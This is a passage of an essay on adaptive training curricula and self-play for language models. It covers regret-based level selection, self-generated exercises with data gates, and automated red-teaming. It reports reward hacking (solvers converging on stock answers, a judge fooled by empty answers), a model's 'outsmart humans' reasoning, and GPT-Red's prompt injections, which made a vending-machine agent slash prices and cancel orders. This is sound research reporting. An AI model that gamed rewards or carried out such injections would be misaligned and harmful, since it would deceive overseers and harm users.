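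The two replay methods differ only in how they score terrain, so their results support p(1−p) over the usual regret estimate. But mixing easy and hard terrain at random, without any scoring, did at least as well as either. The counts are crude, because a method with erratic results can enter the top group by being hard to distinguish from the best. Still, they suggest that some of the apparent benefit of a clever curriculum comes from including easy tasks.

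The learner may also be part of the problem. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2026), Prioritized Level Replay kept choosing complex physics tasks that the learner rarely solved, the opposite of the bias towards solved mazes in *No Regrets*. Meanwhile, the learner got worse at predicting which situations would turn out well, and its internal weights kept growing. Limiting the weights and changing how the learner trained its predictions improved results under three curriculum methods, including the p(1−p) rule, without changing how they chose tasks, so a poor result doesn't necessarily mean that the selection rule is bad.

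### A task decided by a coin flip

Suppose a maze ends at two doors, and a coin flip decides which one hides the goal. The learner will succeed half the time no matter how long it practises. The maze's learnability therefore stays at 0.25, the highest possible value, although there is nothing left to learn. The two nearly identical answers about coffee stains had the same problem, since people's choice between them was unpredictable but gave no useful information.

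Rutherford and colleagues limit their method to tasks with no randomness, but hidden information can have a similar effect. If the goal is always behind the left door in one maze and always behind the right door in another that looks the same, the learner has to guess. A learner that guesses at random succeeds 50% of the time in both, so both mazes get the highest learnability score. One that always goes left succeeds 100% of the time in one and 0% in the other, so both get a learnability of 0. Whether the rule wrongly favours these mazes therefore depends on how the learner guesses, whereas it always wrongly favours a maze where a coin flip places the goal.

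PAIRED is also vulnerable because, to reduce noise, it compares the rival's best run on a maze with the learner's average run. If each makes four attempts at the coin-flip maze, the rival has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, while the learner averages 50%. The builder therefore receives a reward of about 0.44, even though neither agent is better at the maze.

Even exact regret doesn't solve the problem. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) mixed ordinary mazes with T-shaped ones in which the learner had to guess which way to turn. A correct guess gave a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so guessing averaged 0, and the regret was 1. The maximum reward in an ordinary maze was 0.9, so regret there could be no higher, even if the learner always failed. The curriculum therefore selected almost only T-mazes, and the learner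 did poorly on ordinary ones.

In another of their experiments, the learner had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. Sometimes it could see which one was correct, and sometimes it had to guess, with the reward and penalty ten times larger. A curriculum based on exact regret almost always made it guess. The learner then did no better than chance, even when it could see the correct lever. The p(1−p) rule would be less likely to select the guessing task, because a success rate of 1 in 64 gives a learnability of only 0.015.

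To address this problem, Beukman and colleagues train until the curriculum settles, keep the learner's behaviour in those tasks fixed, and then continue training without any task that looks the same to the learner. This solved the lever game whenever the answer was visible, but it requires knowing in advance what the learner could observe in each task. They designed these tasks to expose the problem, which has not caused much trouble in earlier benchmarks. They suggest this is partly because the usual estimates of regret are inaccurate. If so, better estimates could make the problem worse.

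### Agents that watch television

Researchers who build curious agents have known about this problem for decades. A curious agent gets a reward when it fails to predict what happens next, which encourages it to explore. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, mostly video games. Many learned to play reasonably well without seeing the score, and one discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros.

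But an agent can also get a curiosity reward from noise. Burda and colleagues put agents in a maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the goal. Agents without a curiosity reward never found the goal, while those with one usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television that the agent could switch to a random channel. The agent couldn't predict the next picture, so it could keep getting curiosity rewards by changing channels. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

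More recent agents are less affected by a noisy television. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), the television reduced the success of two kinds of agent by about 8% and 11%. One kind spent two to four times as long in the television's room as the other.

The first proposed solution was to reward prediction errors only if they shrink over time, an idea that *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces to 1991. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) likewise proposes monitoring learning progress to distinguish ignorance that more data can reduce from noise.

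A curriculum could use the same idea by choosing tasks on which the learner's success rate is rising. A maze where the success rate rises from 30% to 50% would score 0.2, while a coin flip that stays at 50% would score 0. But the change is hard to measure. If the learner attempts a coin-flip task 20 times on each of two occasions, the two success rates will typically differ by around 16 percentage points by chance. A rule that picks the largest improvements from thousands of tasks would therefore still select many coin flips.

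Gilewicz and colleagues included a method based on learning progress. It did best on random terrain for one robot, but on new kinds of terrain it reached the top group for only one of the five robots. Their experiment did not include tasks decided by chance, so it provides little evidence about whether learning progress solves the problem such tasks pose.

### Practising on the wrong amount of ice

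A curriculum can also mislead a learner that has plenty to learn from every task. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give the example of a self-driving car that cannot see black ice. Practising on ice is useful because ice is dangerous. But if the curriculum includes ice too often, the car may learn to drive slowly in good weather, which may be the perfect way to drive on the roads it practised on.

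In one experiment, the learner passes through several rooms and then chooses between an apple and a banana. The apple is correct 70% of the time and the banana 30%, and the reward for choosing correctly is 3 for the apple and 10 for the banana. The banana is the better choice because its average reward is 3.0, compared with 2.1 for the apple. But if a curriculum made the apple correct 80% of the time, the averages would be 2.4 for the apple and 2.0 for the banana, and the learner would learn the wrong choice. In practice, the regret-based curriculum kept changing which fruit was usually correct, and its learner did worse than one trained on random levels.

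A simple safeguard is to let the curriculum choose the rooms but draw the correct fruit at its real frequency. This worked well for the fruit, but on icy roads it would leave the car with little practice on ice. Jiang and colleagues let the curriculum choose icy roads, but they correct what the car learns from them. At each step, a second simulator redraws the ice at its real frequency given what the car has experienced so far, and the car learns from that outcome. The car can then practise recovering from ice without learning to expect it everywhere.

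They tested this on simulated race tracks.

| Training method | Score with realistic ice | Score with ice on 40% of the track |
|---|---|---|
| Random tracks | 581 | 95 |
| Regret-based curriculum | 543 | 43 |
| Curriculum with ice at its real frequency | 618 | 75 |
| Curriculum with corrected outcomes | 616 | 195 |

The car actually encountered less ice under the uncorrected curriculum than on random tracks. Scores are higher on clear tracks, so the curriculum could find more regret there. Designers may therefore not know in advance which way a curriculum will distort the learner's experience.

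The correction requires a simulator that can return to any exact state, and someone has to know how common ice really is. Like the weights that correct a biased test, it also requires every relevant situation to have some chance of appearing, so it can't help with situations the builder can't build.

Testing on the same kind of tasks used in training would not reveal this gap. For one of the robots that Gilewicz and colleagues studied, training on random terrain that was always easy and training that raised the difficulty after success both led to a success rate of about 62% on random test terrain. On structured terrain such as stairs and trenches, which neither training method included, the success rates were 39% and 46%, respectively. For three of the five robots, the best method on random terrain was not the best on structured terrain.

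Even the structured terrain consisted of slopes, steps, gaps and bumps, much like the training terrain. Eight numbers described all the terrain the robots could practise on, and no combination of them produces deep mud. Someone who wants a robot to cross a muddy field would have to add mud to the simulator, or at least test the robot in mud.

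## Language models that write their own exercises

A language model can write a task about almost anything, including situations that a few numbers can't describe. Several research groups therefore have a model write its own exercises and learn by solving them. A proposer writes the tasks and a solver attempts them, and often one model plays both roles with different instructions. This saves people from writing thousands of problems, but the solutions are harder to check than in a maze, where reaching the goal shows that the learner has succeeded. A written question needs an answer key, and the model that wrote the question may not be able to answer it correctly.

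### An answer key from Python

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gets the answers by running code. The proposer writes a short Python program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The solver sees part of this information and has to predict the output, find an input that leads to a given output, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. In the last case it sees only half of the pairs, so a program that merely lists those pairs fails on the others.

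The solver trains only on tasks that pass three checks. The program must run without errors and return something, avoid a list of risky software packages, and give the same output when Python runs it twice. A filter that controls which self-written tasks enter training is called a data gate.

The solver earns a reward for correct answers. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate p on the task:

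$$r=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } p=0 \text{ or } p=1,\\ 1-p & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A task that the solver gets right 10% of the time earns 0.9, and one it gets right 90% of the time earns 0.1. Impossible tasks earn nothing, so the proposer gains nothing from the written equivalent of walling off the goal. But some useless tasks still earn a reward. A program that prints whether the result of an enormous calculation is odd or even passes all three checks, and a solver that can only guess will be right half the time. Like the maze decided by a coin flip, this task keeps earning a reward without teaching anything.

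Training started from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in coding improved from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding tests, and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests, although all its exercises were about code. Its final average across the two was 1.8 percentage points above that of the best earlier model of this size, which had trained on 57,000 curated problems. Larger models gained more, with overall improvements of 5.7 points for 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for 7 billion and 13.2 for 14 billion.

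Teaching the proposer which tasks to write contributed little to this improvement. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver role of a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model, the overall score rose from 39.8% to 45.4%. Training both roles raised it to 46.8%. *CompassPlay* (2026), which introduces a different reward for the proposer, repeated the comparison with the coding model. Training the proposer with the Absolute Zero reward added about 2 points on coding and nothing on mathematics. Most of the benefit seems to come from practising on plenty of tasks with reliable answers.

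Zhao and colleagues also noticed some worrying reasoning when they trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. In one example, the model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that self-training systems still need human oversight. A few odd sentences from a small model are weak evidence that it had a plan, and only a comparison with the untrained model would show whether self-play caused them. But the reward depended only on the final answer and its format, so nothing in training discouraged such reasoning as long as the answer was right.

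### Letting the majority decide

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, do without a program that checks answers. They start with two copies of a model and train one as the proposer, which writes mathematics questions, and the other as the solver. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If p̂ is the share of answers that match the label, the proposer's reward is

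$$1-2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|,$$

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. A question earns the full 1 if five of the ten answers agree, 0.4 if eight agree, and 0 if all ten do. Huang and colleagues then keep the questions on which three to seven answers match the label, and train the solver to give the majority's answer.

This can work because the majority answer is often more likely to be correct than a single attempt. Suppose six of ten answers to a question are 12, which is correct, and the other four are different mistakes. The label is 12, and training makes the solver more reliable. On another question, only three answers are correct and five contain the same mistake. This question also passes the filter and earns the proposer more than the first, but its label is wrong, so training teaches the solver to make that mistake every time.

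Huang and colleagues tracked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model over four rounds of training. They estimated how many labels were correct by comparing the labels with answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o and, in a separate check, from Google's Gemini.

| Round | Correct labels, according to GPT-4o | Correct labels, according to Gemini | Solver's average score in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 42.6% |
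| 1 | 79% | 71% | 48.1% |
| 2 | 69% | 56% | 48.4% |
| 3 | 63% | 49% | 49.1% |
| 4 | – | 42% | 46.5% |

The model gained 6.5 points in mathematics by the third round, about as much as it gained from training on a set of human-labeled problems. Its average on general reasoning tests also rose, from 26.3% to 31.2%. But most of the mathematics gain came in the first round, and by the fourth the solver was getting worse.

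The labels become less accurate because of how the proposer is rewarded. As the solver improves, the proposer has to write harder questions to keep the solver's answers divided, and the majority answer is more often wrong on harder questions. The solver from the first round scored 59% on questions from that round but only 47% on those from the third. These figures treat GPT-4o's answers as correct. The figures were lower with Gemini as the judge, which suggests that the exact percentages depend on the judge, but the same decline appeared with both.

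Wrong labels do not fully explain why the solver eventually got worse. A model with 0.6 billion parameters began to decline when 71% of its labels were still correct, while the larger model kept improving until only about half were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-written data also makes a model's output less varied and amplifies its biases. When one model filled both roles, its labels were less accurate from the start, at 63%, and its score peaked after the first round. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model that solves its own questions is overconfident.

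### The same loop with and without a gate

Both methods change the rewards and the filter together, so it is hard to tell which one keeps training stable. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) varied them separately. It used the same 4-billion-parameter model as Huang and colleagues, with one copy in both roles. The task, predicting a Python program's output, came from Absolute Zero.

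The solver received one of two rewards. The grounded reward was for matching Python's output. For the self-agreement reward, the solver gave 16 answers, and each answer's reward was the fraction of the 16 that matched it, including itself, regardless of Python's output. The proposer's reward was the solver's error rate, measured against either Python's output or the output the proposer had given as correct.

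With the gate on, a task entered the training pool only if its program ran and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, any task in a readable format could enter. Pu and colleagues also ran every combination on a matching task in a tiny artificial language, whose programs can output only a single whole number.

| Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Gate | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy on the twin task |
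|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Python's output | Python's output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Python's output | Self-agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Its own claim | Self-agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Python's output | Python's output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Its own claim | Python's output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Python's output | Self-agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
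| Its own claim | Self-agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On the twin task, the artificial language's interpreter takes the place of Python.

In Python, every run with the gate learned, and every run without it collapsed. In the third row of results, accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.67 even though neither role received a reward based on the true output. The gate only ensured that each program had a definite output, and that was enough for the solver to learn from its own majority answer.

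### Why bad tasks pay more

With a self-agreement reward, a bad task can do a lot of damage, because a solver that can't answer it can still earn a high reward. On a good task, the reward works as it should. Suppose a program outputs 42, and the solver answers 42 in ten of its 16 attempts and makes a different mistake in each of the other six. Each correct answer earns 10/16, or 0.63, and each mistake earns 1/16, or 0.06, so training makes 42 more likely.

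Now suppose the program crashes before it outputs anything. Tracing the code carefully no longer leads to a correct answer, but the solver's answers can still match if it defaults to a stock answer such as 0. If all 16 answers are 0, each receives the maximum reward of 1, so the broken program yields a higher reward than the working one.

The stock answer can then spread to working programs, where answering 0 every time also earns a reward of 1 and is much easier than tracing the code. Training compares the 16 answers and reinforces those with higher rewards. Once all the answers are the same, they receive the same reward, so training no longer corrects them. The broken tasks also remain in the pool and affect what the proposer writes next.

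Pu and colleagues measured how far the solver's self-agreement reward exceeded its true accuracy. Without the gate, this gap approached its maximum of 1 within about 200 training steps, as the solver's answers became almost unanimous and almost all wrong. The gap stayed small when the gate was in place and the proposer relied on its own claims.

Grounded rewards failed for a different reason. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depends on information the solver isn't given. For example, a program that prints a set of words may list them in a different order each time. Python's output from one run counts as the correct answer, so even a perfect solver can match it only by luck. The pool filled with such programs, and the reward became uninformative.

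The proposer's reward may have made this worse. The formula in *Survive or Collapse* gives the proposer the full reward of 1 for a task that the solver always gets wrong, whereas Absolute Zero gives it nothing. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training with Absolute Zero's reward would fail as badly without a gate.

### A better-informed proposer that did no good

Without the gate, and with a solver rewarded for agreeing with itself, training collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used Python's output than when it used the proposer's own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They attribute it to the proposer writing cleaner, better-structured programs when it has access to the truth, which makes it easier for the solver to reach unanimous answers. The truth helps the proposer choose tasks but doesn't reach the solver, whose reward still depends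 only on agreement, so the better tasks speed up the collapse. With the gate on, pairing the Python-based proposer reward with the agreement-based solver reward gave an accuracy of 0.67.

This explanation is less convincing than the rest of the study. In it, clean tasks make empty agreement easier, but in the account of the collapse itself, ambiguous tasks do. Both could be true at different stages of training, but the final accuracies aren't enough to tell. In Python, both runs ended near zero. On the twin task, the run with the better-informed proposer ended at 0.38 and the other at 0.18, so the extra information may even have helped there.

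The twin task also limits the main conclusion. In that task, solvers with a grounded reward stayed close to their starting accuracy even without a gate, because the language can't produce ambiguous outputs for a gate to filter out. Solvers with a self-agreement reward still collapsed. The falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are much too large to be chance, but the gains with the gate are less certain, because each accuracy comes from 150 problems and has a standard error of about 0.04.

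Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate matters more than the reward. That holds for Python, but on the twin task a grounded reward was enough to prevent collapse. In both cases, every task must have one definite answer, guaranteed either by a filter or by the language itself.

### A leak that the average score hides

Real filters make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues also tested a leaky gate, which admitted every program that passed the check and a fixed percentage of those that failed. The share of bad tasks in training depends on both this leak rate and how many proposed programs fail the check. If half of them fail, a leak rate of 40% would make about 29% of the admitted tasks bad. Both roles trained without access to Python's output.

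| Leak rate | Accuracy on predicting outputs | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.674 | The difference between self-agreement and true accuracy was 0.16 |
| 5% | 0.668 | The difference rose to 0.44 |
| 20% | 0.651 | Both validation scores stayed above their starting values |
| 40% | 0.004 | A mixed validation score was 0.329, compared with 0.313 before training |
| 70% | Not given separately | The mixed score was 0.305, compared with 0.316 before training |

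At 5%, the solver's agreement with itself had already started to diverge from the correctness of its answers, but its test results had barely changed. At 40%, it had completely lost the skill it was practising, while the mixed score, which includes easier and less closely related tasks, looked normal. Someone who watched only that score would have concluded that training was harmless, though they might have noticed that it wasn't helping, because the score reached 0.619 with a strict gate.

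Only someone who knows the true answers to some of the training tasks can get the early warning. Those answers are almost free for Python tasks, but a team using majority votes would have to pay for a sample of reliable labels, as Huang and colleagues did when they consulted GPT-4o and Gemini.

Tightening the gate only at the start did not help either. In one run, Pu and colleagues kept it strict for 150 steps and then let the leak rate rise to 5%. The solver was about as accurate as one trained under a strict gate throughout until step 400, but by step 500 its accuracy was 0.48, compared with 0.69 for the other solver. A 5% leak from the beginning had done almost no harm, so the effect of a small leak seems hard to predict.

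Training on a fixed set of problems can tolerate more errors than self-play. Pu and colleagues cite a study in which training still achieved most of the usual gain when up to 15% of the checker's verdicts were wrong. They argue that self-play is more fragile because a bad task affects later tasks as well as the solver.

### Checking every possible input

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses formal verification, which is much stricter than running a program twice to check that its output is stable for one input. The proposer writes a specification, a mathematical statement of which inputs a program must accept and what its output must satisfy. The solver writes the program in the language Rust, together with a proof that it meets the specification. A verifier called Verus accepts the program only if the proof covers every permitted input. Ordinary software tests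 try a few inputs, so a program can pass them and still be wrong.

A 3-billion-parameter model started from 274 specifications, wrote new ones, and trained on its verified solutions. It solved 25.3% of a separate set of problems at the first attempt, compared with 11.0% for a model trained in the same way on only the original specifications. The largest gain, from 3.8% to 36.8%, came when the model could practise on specifications from the benchmark itself, without seeing any human solutions.

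When Wilf and colleagues trained on all solutions, verified or not, accuracy fell from 25.3% to 11.3%, and the thousands of extra exercises brought almost no improvement. Removing the check on the specifications wasted computing time but did not reduce accuracy. About half of the specifications were invalid, but none of these could affect training because an invalid specification can't have a verified solution. As on the twin task, a sufficiently reliable check on the answers made a separate check on the tasks unnecessary.

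Verification guarantees only that a program meets its specification. If the specification requires only that the output be a sorted list, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Verus can also reject a correct program because it can't verify the proof. Wilf and colleagues therefore train on accepted programs without penalising rejected ones.

Other designs build the validity check into the proposer's reward. In *Skill Self-Play*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warn that a proposer rewarded only for difficulty learns to write ill-posed tasks, because these look difficult. They therefore give the difficulty reward only for valid tasks. The proposer works from a library of "skills", each with instructions, examples and small programs that check tasks of that kind. The method extends self-play to using software tools and solving logic puzzles, with gains of up to 42.9 points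 on tool use and 12.0 on puzzles.

A valid task must also have a reference answer that matches the solver's most common answer. This check catches many faulty reference answers, but it also excludes sound tasks that the solver usually gets wrong. If the proposer and solver make the same mistake, a wrong answer can pass the check.

*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to planning problems, such as finding the cheapest delivery schedule. The proposer describes a problem in words and in equations, and is rewarded only if established optimisation software can find the best solution to the equations. The software cannot check whether the words describe the same problem, so a faulty description could still pass.

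### Rewarding progress on outside problems

A gate ensures that tasks are valid, but they can still be useless. Absolute Zero gives the proposer the same reward for two tasks that the solver gets right 30% of the time, even if one teaches a useful method and the other only involves long sums. *CompassPlay* rewards the proposer for tasks that should help the solver with a set of outside reference problems.

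Training on a task shifts the solver's internal weights in some direction. The method calculates this direction, called a gradient, for the proposed task with its verified answer, and again for the reference problems with their known solutions. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$r=\frac{g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert g_{\text{task}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}.$$

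The reward is 1 if the task would push the weights in the same direction as the reference problems, 0 if the directions are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. Only tasks that the solver gets right some of the time can earn this reward.

In the coding experiment, the reference set consisted of 32 mathematics problems that the proposer never saw. Replacing the Absolute Zero reward with the new one raised the average score from 56.9% to 58.4% on coding and from 47.7% to 50.4% on mathematics. These scores are averages over three runs, which varied so much on mathematics that the larger gain is the less certain one. Calculating the gradients also takes extra time, and when each method ran for about 69 hours on one graphics processor, the new reward's advantage fell to 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

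People keep a small but useful degree of control by picking the 32 reference problems. These problems determine what counts as progress, much as the designer's default policy determined which parent's answer counted. The proposer can still choose how to make that progress.

### Running out of new exercises

That freedom caused trouble when *CompassPlay* moved to theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved and had to write a related one. With no outside reference set this time, the reward compared the new theorem's gradient with that of the original proof, and the easiest way to match it was to copy the original theorem. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Lean could not prevent this because the copies were also true theorems.

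Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed from the original brought the share of near-copies below 0.5%. The solver then needed 40% less computing than with a reward for difficulty alone to prove the same number of theorems. After 150 rounds it had proved 2,031 of 3,323 target theorems, only slightly more than the 2,010 proved with the difficulty reward. These results come from one run per method. Rewarding different wording without matching gradients did worse than the difficulty reward.

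Self-play often becomes repetitive in less obvious ways. Absolute Zero shows the proposer some of its earlier tasks and requires it to write something different. Without these examples, the overall score was 3 points lower. Removing the penalty for similar questions from R-Zero lowered its mathematics score by 3.3 points. When Wilf and colleagues refreshed the examples in the proposer's instructions after every round, 45% of its specifications were unique. When they kept the same examples throughout, 29% were unique, and the solver's results were about a tenth worse.

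Even a strict gate can eventually leave too little to learn from. Late in the run with a strict gate and no access to Python's output, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool. When both roles had that access, Pu and colleagues saw fast progress for 160 steps, slower progress from repeating old tasks, and then stagnation. Letting invalid programs through did not help because they added the wrong kind of variety. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside instead.

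### Subjects without a checker

Most of these methods depend on a check that is easy to run and hard to fool. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that R-Zero is difficult to apply to creative writing or conversation, where no answer is objectively correct. If ten poems on the same subject all differ, a majority vote can't choose among them. When they let the proposer write questions about logic and common sense as well as mathematics, the results were about as good. But they used tests with definite answers, so the results provide little evidence about how the method would work for poems or advice.

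Many questions have a definite answer but no program to check it, such as when a treaty came into force. Self-agreement might work for some of them, as it did in Python once the gate had removed programs without a stable output. Someone would have to filter out ambiguous questions, which may be easier than answering the rest. But even when a question is clear, a model that has learned the wrong date may give that date all ten times, and asking it again will not reveal the mistake.

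*J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge that evolves together with the proposer and solver. A judge could extend self-play to questions whose answers vary in quality but aren't right or wrong. However, the solver could learn to get high scores from the judge without giving better answers, as Gemma-2B did when it raised its win rate with empty answers. The proposer could make this worse by writing more of the questions on which high scores are easiest to get.

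One could measure that danger on programming tasks, where researchers can check answers by running them. The judge would score the answers without access to Python, while the researchers ran every program and kept the results to themselves. If the judge's scores kept rising after true accuracy had stopped rising, as self-agreement did in *Survive or Collapse*, a judge of the same kind would be a poor choice for subjects where nobody can check answers by running them.

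## Models that search for a model's failures

A model that writes tasks can also look for tasks that another model gets badly wrong. Red-teaming is the search for inputs or situations in which a system fails or misbehaves, and people originally did it by hand. In automated red-teaming, a generator proposes a situation, the target responds, and a judge scores how bad the response is. The generator is rewarded for the failures it finds. It can exploit this reward, much as a maze builder rewarded when the solver fails can wall off the goal, so the judge also has to reject failures that don't reveal a flaw in the target.

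Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used a language model to generate test questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. The generator and the chatbot were the same underlying model with different instructions, and a smaller model judged whether the chatbot's replies were offensive. Without any special training, the generator wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them, more than 18,000, drew an offensive reply.

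Perez and colleagues then trained the generator by reinforcement learning with the reward

$$-\log(1-r),$$

where r is the judge's probability that the reply is offensive. The reward is 0.7 if the judge is undecided and 4.6 if it is 99% sure. The most aggressively trained generator drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time. But 78% of its questions contained the same word, because it had settled on one type of question that worked.

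### Why generators repeat themselves

Suppose one type of question exposes a fault 45% of the time and another type 40%. A generator that maximises its average reward will ask only the first type, although the second may expose a different fault almost as often. Perez and colleagues limited this loss of variety by penalising the generator for drifting too far from its untrained version. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and effective as those written by paid human testers.

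However, such a penalty gives the generator no reason to try anything new. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, therefore added novelty rewards, much like those that make curious agents explore video games. Leaving out the drift penalty and a bonus for randomness, their generator maximises

$$R(y)+\lambda_1 B_{\text{words}}(x)+\lambda_2 B_{\text{meaning}}(x),$$

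where R(y) measures how bad the target's response y is. The two B terms are higher the less the test case x resembles earlier ones in wording and in meaning, and the weights λ set how much novelty counts. A success that the generator keeps repeating is therefore worth less and less.

When the target continued film reviews, this generator drew about as many toxic responses as one without novelty rewards, and its test cases were much more varied. When the target followed instructions, the novelty rewards also led to more toxic responses. Rewarding variety in the target's responses instead worked less well, because a generator can get varied responses from test cases it has already tried many times.

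A generator can also earn a novelty reward without finding anything new. *PIPETTE* (2026) found that generators could do this by rewording a few strategies, while their coverage of unseen attacks stopped improving. The theorem writer in *CompassPlay* had similarly copied old theorems and changed the names. *PIPETTE* instead rewards attacks that are not covered by a record of known strategies, which it updates during training. The attacks must also succeed, because otherwise the generator could earn the reward with broken text.

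Using several targets is another way to keep attacks varied. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combined this with a penalty for attacks that resembled earlier successes, and trained the attacker, the defender and the judge in turn. The largest attacker's success rate against one 8-billion-parameter model rose from 22% to 68%. The largest defender's failure rate on a public benchmark fell from 31.5% to 4.6%. The defender received a reward of 1 for a safe and helpful answer, 0 for a plain refusal and −1 for an unsafe answer, so it could not do well by refusing everything. Its scores on general reasoning tests barely changed.

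### GPT-Red and its defenders

OpenAI trained an attacker and its defenders together on a far larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that searches mainly for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in a conversation or in something an agent reads, such as an email, to take control of the agent. The researchers started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally.

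Each round starts with an ordinary task and one of several defenders. The attacker receives a goal, such as making the defender send out private data, and may change one limited part of what the defender will read. It can test attacks on the defender and revise them before submitting a final version. Automatic checks then work like a data gate, rejecting any attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker could not reach. A rejected attack receives no reward.

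If the attack is valid, the defender continues its task. The attacker is rewarded for reaching its goal, and the defender for resisting the attack and finishing the original task. Both then train on the result. Whenever the defender learned to resist one kind of attack, the attacker succeeded less often until it found another.

With only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as the generator in Perez and colleagues' study had done. With several defenders that had different weaknesses, it could do better by learning about each one. In an experiment with nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each. Training only the attacker made it better against the defender it trained against but worse against unfamiliar ones.

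The attackers also exploited grading mistakes. In one task, the defender had to avoid symbols and pictograms, but the program that checked its answers also rejected ordinary Chinese text, so an attacker could score a success even when the defender had done nothing harmful. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this, so someone has to inspect at least a sample of what a search finds.

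GPT-Red was still very good at finding real failures. Wallace and colleagues had it attack GPT-5.1 in scenarios from a 2025 competition in which people had attacked AI agents. It succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI створила ШІ-хакера для пошуку вразливостей* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Some of this advantage came from practising on the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it had to write a single attack, and much better when it could try attacks out first.

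GPT-Red also worked outside these simulations. OpenAI's office has a vending machine run by an AI agent. After practising on a simulation of it, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

### Testing the defender on unfamiliar attacks

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. A model trained on particular attacks may learn to recognise them but remain vulnerable to others. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also excluded some sets of tasks, and all agentic coding, from this training.

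| Test of GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger attacks, and tasks left out of training | GPT-Red | Resisted more than 50%, and up to 89%, depending on the test |
| New attacks in the competition scenarios | GPT-Red | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| Attacks from the 2025 competition | People | None succeeded, after a person corrected one wrong verdict |

The first two tests used attacks that GPT-5.6 had not seen, but GPT-Red, which generated them, had also supplied its training data. GPT-5.6 may have become resistant specifically to the kinds of attack GPT-Red tends to produce. The human attacks are a more independent check but an easier one, since people had succeeded in only 13% of scenarios against the older GPT-5.1. A harder test would be to train a new attacker against GPT-5.6 and measure how far the 4% rises.

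GPT-5.6 also improved against attacks that arrive directly in the conversation. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it failed a sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of these attacks, and InternetUA gives a failure rate of 0.05% on difficult tests of this kind. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks in one especially hard class, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. The remaining 4.1% failure rate is still about 80 times InternetUA's figure. Each rate depends on which attacks are in the test.

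Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that use images, attacks spread over several turns, and attempts to get a model to break its content rules. They also say that its results do not mean it is generally better than people, who may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it would not generate.

### The target as critic and proposer

GPT-Red and its targets are separate models. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the target helps to attack itself. After each failed attack, a critic explains why it failed and a proposer writes the next one. Either can work in the session where the target has just done the task or in a separate session. All the roles use the same model, so differences in ability cannot explain the results.

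The agents worked in four areas, including telecommunications and customer service. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action in the simulated environment. In the table, direct attacks come from the user, and indirect ones are hidden in something the agent reads.

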